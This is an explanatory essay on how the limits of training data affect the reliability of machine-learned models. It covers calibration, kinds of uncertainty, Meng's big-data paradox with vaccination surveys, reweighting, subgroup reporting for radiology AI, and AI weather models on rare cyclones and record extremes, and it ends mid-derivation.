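# How training data limit the reliability of machine-learned systems, and when to reason about the individual case instead

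## What does a model learn from its data, and when is it reliable?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. To make a spam filter, a programmer collects emails that people have already sorted and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces their sorting, so she doesn't have to write the rule herself. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes a description of a case (the words of an email, a patient's test results) and returns an answer, often with a probability. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes how employers now consult such models about whom to interview, lenders about loans, and judges about bail. How reliable a model's answers are depends on how well its examples match the cases it is later used on.

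Write x for the description of a case and y for the right answer. The training data are n pairs, (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n). A loss function puts a number on each mistake; the simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training means choosing, from some family of candidate functions, the function f with the smallest average loss over the examples:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

If the family consists of straight lines, a formula gives the best one. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the algorithm changes them a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the average error. Both methods normally give every example the same weight and take no account of cases missing from the data.

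### From the examples to new cases

A model needs a low average loss over the deployment population, the cases on which people will use it, since the training examples already have answers. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the assumption that connects the training examples to that population. The examples are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution P over descriptions and answers together, and the new cases also come from P. P can have any shape, and nobody knows it at the time of training. If the assumption holds, we can estimate the error on the whole population from the error on a random sample, as in an opinion poll.

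Even then the training error can make the model look better than it is, because the algorithm chose f to do well on these examples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate this with measurements of the force needed to drag objects of different weights. The points lie almost on a straight line. A complicated curve can run through every point, for a training error of zero, while the straight line misses most of them slightly. Whether the curve or the line predicts better for new objects depends on the true relationship, which the training error alone cannot establish. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples as a test set and report the error on those. But the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it can reveal that the model fits the training examples too closely, but not that the source differs from the deployment population.

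The assumption is much more plausible for some tasks than for others. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think it is safe for recognising handwritten digits, where the examples come from many different writers. Their counterexample is drug discovery, where testing whether a compound is useful takes expensive laboratory work, so chemists have tested only a few compounds, chosen by hand. A low average loss on those compounds is weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

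### Accuracy is an average

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. Cen and Raghavan point out that training minimises an average, that developers then report average scores, and that a good average guarantees nothing for any particular person.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 have a common type of a disease and 100 have a rare type. A model classifies 98% of the common cases correctly (882 patients) but only 60% of the rare ones (60 patients). Its overall accuracy of 94.2% is correct but describes neither group. Patients with the rare type are a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 58 errors, more than two thirds.

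Training alone does little to correct this. One more percentage point of accuracy among the common patients adds nine right answers, as many as a nine-point improvement among the rare ones. The problem can persist even when the data are representative, meaning that they contain the relevant kinds of case in the proportions, and with the relationships, that hold in the deployment population. If one patient in ten has the rare type, a training set with one in ten has the right proportions but may still leave the model with 60% accuracy for those patients.

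The 94.2% accuracy also depends on this mix of patients. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare type, the model's accuracy would drop to 79%, even if it performed just as well on each type as before.

### Confidence and calibration

Many models attach a probability to their own answer, and this probability is what people mean by the model's confidence. It is useful only if it corresponds to something. The usual requirement is calibration: of the cases to which the model gives 70%, about 70% should turn out so. In symbols, for every probability p that the model gives out,

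Pr(Y = 1 | the model gives p) = p

where Y = 1 means that the event occurs.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the usefulness of calibration with a looser definition, which requires the probabilities for a set of events to add up to the number that occur. Suppose a hospital adds up the emergency risks of 200 patients and gets 14. If the risks are calibrated for that set, 14 of the patients will have an emergency, and the hospital can staff the ward accordingly. Höltgen points out that calibration gives the number of events without identifying which will occur. That is enough for someone who cares about each event equally and only needs the total.

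Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease and a model gives everyone a 10% chance of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the people given that probability are ill, but it doesn't help a doctor tell who they are. If it must give a yes-or-no diagnosis, it will call everyone healthy and be 90% accurate without finding one sick patient. More generally, Simeone's lecture notes, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), state that a predictor which always returns the base rate, ignoring everything about the case, meets the definition of calibration as well as the best possible predictor. The base-rate model lacks what *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) calls sharpness, which is roughly how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions account for.

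A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image-recognition neural network mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Two such errors don't prove that the network is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model should be wrong about one time in eight when it gives a probability of 88%. Confident errors become a problem when they occur more often than the stated probabilities imply, or when they are concentrated in one kind of case.

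Errors can be concentrated in one group even when a model is perfectly calibrated overall. If the model assigns 94.2% confidence to every answer for the thousand patients, that confidence exactly matches its overall accuracy, and it will pass a calibration check over the whole group. Yet 40% of its answers for patients with the rare type are wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, and that the test's average reliability is a poor substitute.

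### Reliable under which conditions?

The accuracy and calibration described so far apply to one population under one set of conditions. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when either changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering the idea that a robust system gets gradually worse under stress instead of failing all at once. They study AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks on their own, and measure robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that stays at 60% scores 1 even though it is less accurate in both conditions.

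Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability, along with consistency (repeated runs of the same task give the same result), predictability (the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (failures do limited harm). Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally, which is debatable, but they also report the measures separately, so readers can weight them differently.

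Robustness here must cover a model's confidence as well as its answers. If conditions worsen and accuracy falls, the probabilities the model gives should fall too. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that the probabilities from models for satellite images did not fall far enough.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply engineers' long-standing definition of reliability to AI. A reliable system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and there is evidence that it does. They argue that average accuracy on a standard test measures only capability. By this definition, a claim that a model is reliable is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the population and the period. The evidence no longer supports the claim once those conditions have materially changed.

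### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. She can look up the word in a dictionary, but studying a fair coin won't tell her how the next toss will land. Her uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that more or better data would reduce it. Her uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, which means that it remains however much data of the same kind she gathers.

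Someone who has to bet immediately may not care which kind of uncertainty she faces, but the difference matters when she can wait. A doctor can order another test or ask a specialist, which is worth doing only if there is more to find out. She can't tell from a single probability whether there is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% but have too little data to trust that number.

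The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on what people have recorded. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine guessing a person's sex from height alone. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any guess about such people will be wrong at least 40% of the time. Collecting more heights will not reduce that error, but measuring something else about each person might. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, therefore define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the recorded features, as the variation in the outcome that remains among cases with the same features. By that definition, even the uncertainty in a dice roll is aleatoric only for someone who has not measured how the dice were thrown.

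"More data" is ambiguous in a second way, since it can mean more data from the same source or data from a new one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with two regions. All the training data come from region A, where the outcome is a fair coin toss. The question is about region B, where the outcome is always the same, but nobody knows which of two values it takes, and nothing in region A gives a clue. A million more records from A would not change the uncertainty about B, but one record from B would remove it. This uncertainty looks irreducible to anyone who collects more data only from A, but it comes from ignorance, so it is best counted as epistemic.

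The example is deliberately extreme. If even a small share of the records come from B, the uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate, though the smaller that share is, the more records are needed. Whether more data would help therefore depends on where the data would come from.

### How data fall short

Six causes are enough here to explain what can go wrong between the world and the training data. Cen and Raghavan give a similar list, and Gruber and colleagues give a longer one.

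- The selection is unrepresentative. The hand-picked compounds are one case, and surveys are another, since people who do not answer tend to differ from people who do.
- There are too few cases of some kind. With ten examples of a rare disease, the fitted model depends heavily on which ten patients happened to come in.
- The world changes after the data come in, so that a relationship which held during training holds no longer.
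- Someone measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing badly. Gruber and colleagues show that errors in the recorded answers bias a classifier unless they happen to cancel out exactly, and that this bias does not shrink as the dataset grows.
- A variable that affects the outcome is missing from the records. The model then has to give the same answer to people who differ in just the respect that matters.
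- The model is too simple for the relationship. A straight line fitted to a curve will be about right along some stretches and badly off along others.

The last item is strictly a fault in the choice of model, not in the data, but the visible result is the same: a rule that works for many cases and fails for some. More data of the same kind directly fixes only the problem of having too few cases. For the other five problems, it may do nothing or may make a wrong answer look better supported.

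Different flaws in the training data can also produce the same accuracy and confidence. The model that got 60% of the rare patients right, with 94.2% confidence in each answer, may have been trained on too few of them, or their records may lack the one test that would tell them apart, or the doctors who supplied the labels may often have got the diagnosis wrong. The doctor can't tell from these numbers whether to collect more records, order a new test or distrust the labels.

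The remaining questions are how these shortfalls lead to confident errors, whether anyone can notice the errors in time, and when the shortfalls are a reason to look at the individual case instead of relying on the average.

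## Why can a larger dataset give a more confident wrong answer?

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a country's adults support a policy. If she picks people at random and they all answer, a larger sample will usually bring her estimate closer to the true share. But if supporters are slightly more willing to answer than opponents, a larger sample brings her estimate closer to a number that is too high, and her margin of error still shrinks. This is selection bias, because whether a case gets into the data depends on the thing she is trying to measure. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how large the error is.

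### Meng's identity

Take a population of N people, n of whom are in the dataset, so that the recorded share is f = n/N. Let Y be the outcome, here 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 for a person in the dataset and 0 for a person outside it. Then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of Y, which measures how much people differ. If everyone held the same opinion, σ would be zero and one answer would be enough. The middle factor depends on how much of the population is missing. It is about 10 when the dataset covers 1% of people, 1 when it covers half, and 0 when it covers everyone. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between being in the data and the outcome. It is positive if supporters are more likely than opponents to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely.

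The identity follows from writing the sample mean as the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the middle factor when divided by f. The proof doesn't depend on how people entered the dataset, so the identity holds for random samples, website users and government files, as long as the recorded answers are true.

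The usual margin of error, about 2σ/√n, doesn't include ρ because it assumes random sampling, under which ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size. If we put that value into the identity, the population size cancels and the error is roughly σ/√n, provided the sample is a small part of the population. For the 232 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, 1/√N is about 0.00007, but ρ can be larger than that when people decide for themselves whether to answer.

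The pollster also cannot calculate ρ from her own data, because everyone in the data has R = 1. She needs an outside figure to compare with, such as an election result.

### What a large biased sample is worth

One way to express the damage is the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error. By Meng's identity, the squared error of the biased sample is ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ². For a random sample of m people, where m is a small part of the population, the expected squared error is σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

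effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together reached at most 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. He compared a large online survey with the votes cast and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Trump. The effective sample size is then (0.01/0.99) / 0.005², or about 400.

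Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Even a correlation of 0.005 between how people vote and whether they answer a poll can cause it. Suppose voters are evenly split, and 1.05% of one side and 0.95% of the other answer, which produces that correlation. The respondents then divide 52.5% to 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. With 2.3 million answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, so the truth lies about 76 standard errors from the estimate. A pollster with 400 random answers would typically be just as far off, but she would report a margin of five points, which would usually include the truth.

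A biased dataset improves only slowly as it grows to cover more of the population. If ρ is 0.05, an estimate based on answers from half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, is no more accurate than one based on 400 random answers. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) describes why people expect faster improvement. A sample of 99% of the population would have almost no error even if the selection were somewhat biased, so it seems that any dataset should improve steadily as it approaches 99%.

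A small survey isn't always the better choice, since people refuse to answer small surveys too. Meng compares a survey that approaches 1% of the population and gets a 60% response rate with an administrative file that covers 80% of the population. The file gives the more accurate average unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times. So the choice depends on how selection in the two sources compares, which someone has to judge from outside knowledge.

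### The vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely measure ρ, because doing so requires the true population figure, which is what the survey is meant to estimate. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys of American adults.

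| Survey | How it recruited people | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for people who had none | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

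The smallest survey did best. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Census intervals missed it in almost every wave. The Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a chart, yet Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. A rough check supports this, because an error of 17 points is what one would expect from a random sample of eight or nine people when a little over half the population has had a dose.

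The surveys overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered them. People without a four-year college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points. Its organisers adjusted for age and gender but not explicitly for education or race. The missing adjustments can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Rural residents and supporters of one party may also have been less likely to answer, but neither large survey recorded party support.

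Bradley and colleagues also adjusted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data only for age and gender, much as the Facebook data had been. Its error rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points in the same period. So most of the smaller survey's advantage in that wave came from something other than its more elaborate adjustments, most likely careful recruitment.

The Facebook researchers recommended their survey for comparisons over time, but it also exaggerated the rise in vaccination, because its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. The error could have grown even if people's habits of answering surveys had not changed. Early in 2021, vaccination depended mostly on eligibility. Later it depended more on personal choice, and the people who chose to be vaccinated may also have been the people who tend to answer surveys.

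The official counts were imperfect, although Bradley and colleagues checked how their results would change if the counts were off by 5% or 10%. The three surveys also worded their questions differently, which can add to the error. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed the official figure, so a small sample does not by itself prevent error. But the pattern did recur in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey there with a median of 25,000 responses, against 14% for one with 2,700.

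### From averages to predictions

Meng's identity concerns a population average, and he left predictions about individuals to a later paper. Part of it also applies unchanged to a prediction model's error rate on a test set, which is a sample mean with the loss on each case in place of Y. If the cases the model gets wrong are less likely to enter the test set, the measured accuracy will be too high. A million test cases from the same source will only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

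The analogy is looser for a model's predictions, because a model can give different answers for different descriptions. For people with description x, it learns roughly the average outcome among the recorded people with that description. The correlation that matters is therefore the one *within* each group of similar people. If a survey reaches too many graduates, its overall vaccination rate will be too high, but a model that predicts vaccination from education may still be right about graduates and non-graduates separately, provided that, at each level of education, the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

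The Census survey is a reason not to assume that. Its organisers adjusted for age, sex, race and education, but a large error remained. Unless many people misreported their vaccinations, respondents must have differed from non-respondents who matched them on these four features. A model trained on the survey answers to predict vaccination from the same features would have overestimated the vaccination rate for many kinds of people, and more answers from the same source would not have improved it.

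The formula for effective sample size also transfers poorly to other settings. It needs a fixed population, but a model for next year's patients has no definite N. ρ also changes with the share of people recorded, even if their behaviour doesn't. The ratio between the rates at which two kinds of case are recorded is more stable. In the election example, response rates of 1.05% and 0.95% lead to the same 2.5-point error in a town as in a country, and so would rates of 10.5% and 9.5%.

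More data helps a prediction model when the only problem is too few cases of some kind. If 1% of patients are over 85, a dataset of a million has about 10,000 of them, which may be plenty to learn from. But extra records can't fix a bias in which patients over 85 come in. If the hospital sees only those fit enough to travel, the model will learn only about them, and with 10,000 cases it may look very reliable.

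### Reweighting

If the training data contain the wrong mix of cases and somebody knows the right mix, there is a standard correction. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x)

where the two terms are the frequency of description x in the deployment population and in the training data. The loss on each example is multiplied by its weight before averaging. To work out the weights, a developer needs descriptions of the deployment cases but not their right answers, which are usually the expensive part.

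Suppose a dataset of 1,000 scans has 900 from patients under 65 and 100 from older patients, while the two groups are equally common at the hospital that will use the model. To match the hospital's mix, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older patient gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the model misreads 5% of the younger patients' scans and 20% of the older patients', its raw error rate is 6.5%, but its weighted rate is 12.5%, which is what the hospital should expect. Using the same weights in training makes the two groups' error rates count equally. This matters most for a model too simple to fit both groups well, because the weights then determine which group's errors it reduces. A flexible model with enough data on each group may change little.

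Uneven weights reduce precision. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the actual size, n, by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. By this formula, the 1,000 scans in the example give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. In the Census survey, the weights reduce the precision of 75,000 responses to that of roughly 16,000 equally weighted ones, not counting any remaining bias.

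The loss becomes severe when one kind of case is very rare in the training data. If only ten of the 1,000 scans came from older patients, each would get a weight of 50, and the whole set would be about as informative as 40 equally weighted scans. Misreading one of those ten would add five percentage points to the measured error rate. Developers often cap the largest weights to make the result more stable, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

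If the data include no older patients, p_training(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. There is no loss to multiply, so the model's predictions for these patients are based on data about other people.

Even moderate weights work only if the relationship between description and outcome is the same in both populations. They can correct the proportion of graduates in a survey, but not a difference between the graduates who answered and those who didn't. Someone also has to estimate the weights, and Meng warns that when the estimated chance of being recorded is very low, a small error in it can produce an enormous weight. He accepts that weighting often reduces the error of a large self-selected dataset, but thinks it is unlikely to make the dataset as good as a random sample of the same size.

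### How often can anyone check?

Reweighting a dataset, or checking whether a model works for a particular group, requires knowing how many members of that group are in the data and how the model performed on them. Published studies of commercial medical imaging products seldom report both. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, 83 reported performance for such groups, and 77 (14%) did both.

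Race and ethnicity were reported least often, with both figures in eight studies. The review found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report performance by group, or that manufacturer funding affected whether studies did so. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined in Japan came with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

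A product can have good overall sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly flags, and still miss many patients in one group. Walston and colleagues calculate a worst case. One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, so it would miss 16 out of 100 sick patients. If 47 of the 100 were women and all 16 missed patients were among them, the sensitivity for women would be 31 out of 47, or 66%. For a smaller group, sensitivity could be zero. If 14 of the 100 patients were Asian, a product could miss all 14 and still have an overall sensitivity of 85%.

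These are arithmetic limits, and nobody has shown that any product performs this badly. The calculation also assumes that each group makes up the same share of sick patients as of all patients tested, which may be wrong. But without results by group, a buyer can't rule out a large gap.

Many studies are too small to compare groups of patients, even if their authors publish everything. For a product that finds about 90% of tuberculosis cases, Walston and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of the sexes needs about 139 men and 139 women with the disease. If one patient in ten has it, the study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small. Each sex usually makes up about half the patients, but if a group makes up only 5%, a study that enrolled patients as they arrived would need about 28,000 people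 to include 1,400 from that group.

The review has its own limits. One author designed and carried it out, the search ended in November 2024, and it measured what researchers reported, not how well the products worked for each group. Manufacturers may also have unpublished results.

Some studies exclude certain patients by design. According to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women and almost all trials excluded children. Better reporting would not help a doctor decide whether to use such a device on a child, because those trials have no results for children.

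## What does a model do with cases that were rare or absent in its training data?

Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to 300 patients and none has a seizure. That is good evidence that seizures are uncommon among such patients, but it doesn't show that they never happen. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no seizure in 300 independent patients would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

More generally, if an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

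p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is a 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that has not yet occurred. For 300 patients it is 1%, so a hospital that went on to treat 20,000 people might see as many as 200 seizures. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 patients without a seizure.

The bound holds only for the population the 300 patients came from. If the hospital never gave the drug to people with epilepsy, its records give no bound on the rate among them, no matter how many other patients it treats.

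A model trained on these records has no examples of seizures to learn from. A function that would recognise the patients at risk and a function that always predicts "no seizure" can have the same average loss on the 300 examples, so training does not favour the first. The model's prediction for a patient at risk depends on how its function happens to extend beyond the examples. One way to find out is to remove a kind of case from the training data and then test the model on it.

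### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather. It takes a description of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses each prediction as the next input to forecast several days ahead. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records.

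The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, but none with a strong cyclone | About as good as Full |
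| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, also a quarter of the total | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, between Full and No strong cyclones |
| None in the North Atlantic | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, between Full and No strong cyclones |

The 988 hPa cut removes roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms on the usual five-point scale. The random set is a control. If training on it had also produced poor forecasts, the smaller amount of data could have been the cause.

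Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random models predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly regain strength, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm and seen no sign in the output that the forecast was wrong.

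The same thing happened across the other storms. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm stronger than any in the reduced training set, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths it had been trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of the strongest storms about as well as the other models did. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

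The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that condensing water releases, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were more useful. The models that had lost only one basin's strong storms predicted that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. They did about as well as the full model on three of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific. They may have done worse on the rest simply because they had too few strong storms to learn from, since about half of those that the worldwide cut removed were in the Western Pacific.

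Missing training examples explain the model's failure on strong cyclones better than a lack of built-in physical laws does. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, the balance between pressure and wind around a cyclone's centre. The model trained on the full data violated it about as badly as the model trained without strong cyclones, but still forecast strong cyclones fairly well. Reweighting the training data can't supply the missing examples.

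The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it needs relatively little computing power to train, though each of the 25 copies still took about a week on four graphics processors. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation.

### Does the same thing happen with record-breaking weather?

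Retraining is expensive, so other researchers have tested existing models on record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison covers every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place went beyond its record for that calendar month since 1979. These cases include 162,751 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately, and tens of thousands of records for cold and wind.

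Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on average, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a heat record exceeded the previous one, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the highest value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

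Two later papers dispute that conclusion, mainly because of what the three AI models were predicting. Each model gives a single number, and training with squared error makes that number the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is 38 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If we look only at the days that turned out above 40 °C, that forecast is always more than two degrees too low, and on the days above 42 °C, it is more than four degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, even though nobody could have made a better forecast of the average.

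HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so nothing pulls it towards the average in this way. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, therefore argue that the comparison does not separate the type of forecast from its quality. Zhang and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection and repeated their test on events where the forecast, instead of the outcome, broke the record. HRES still did better, which is harder to explain by the choice of events.

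A fairer comparison uses models that give probabilities. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, and the share of them that break the record is used as the probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

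Much of that gap came from correctable faults in the physics-based ensemble. After a standard statistical adjustment, it missed only 9% to 16% of records. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the unadjusted physics-based ensemble's, GenCast's was 21% better, and the adjusted ensemble's was 14% better.

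*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. Its main score covers both the probability of a record and its size. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one on heat and 34% to 41% better on cold. On wind, three scored better and a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse.

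These scores need careful reading because they also improve when a model gives low probabilities and no record occurs. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases without a record. That is a real improvement, since false alarms do harm, but it isn't evidence that the model forecasts the records themselves better. There were only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, far beyond the old records, and some probably came from the same heatwave. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Its overall score was still much better, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred.

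The results also depend on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the European Centre's operational analyses for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI ensembles were clearly better when judged by the operational analyses, but the results were mixed when judged by ERA5. The AI ensembles were again better when judged by measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7% to 19% for records.

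So the newest AI ensembles probably do forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based one. This doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a local record is a much weaker kind of novelty. A temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole world was trained on Madrid's weather too. Van Velthoven and colleagues also make this point. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* is about Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well and which may be another example. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere from the training data, and their models did much better when they removed them from only one ocean.

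Cyclones are still harder for AI weather models to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that allowed a comparison, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Unusual paths can also be difficult. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon paths overall, but not on rare sudden turns like that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

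The trouble with wind may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones added a database of past cyclones to the usual training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution model. Better records of rare storms seem to help a great deal, but this result doesn't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

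### Estimating how much is missing

The cyclone researchers knew which cases were missing because they had removed them. Usually nobody has a list of the missing cases, but it is still possible to estimate how often they will come up.

Suppose the hospital records one diagnosis for each of 300 patients, and 30 of the diagnoses appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not yet in the records is 30/300, or 10%. We can see why by setting aside each patient in turn and checking whether that patient's diagnosis appears among the other 299. It is missing exactly when it occurs only once in the full records, which is true for 30 of the 300 patients.

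The mathematics is almost as short. If a diagnosis has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once among N patients is N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1). Dividing by N and adding up over all diagnoses gives

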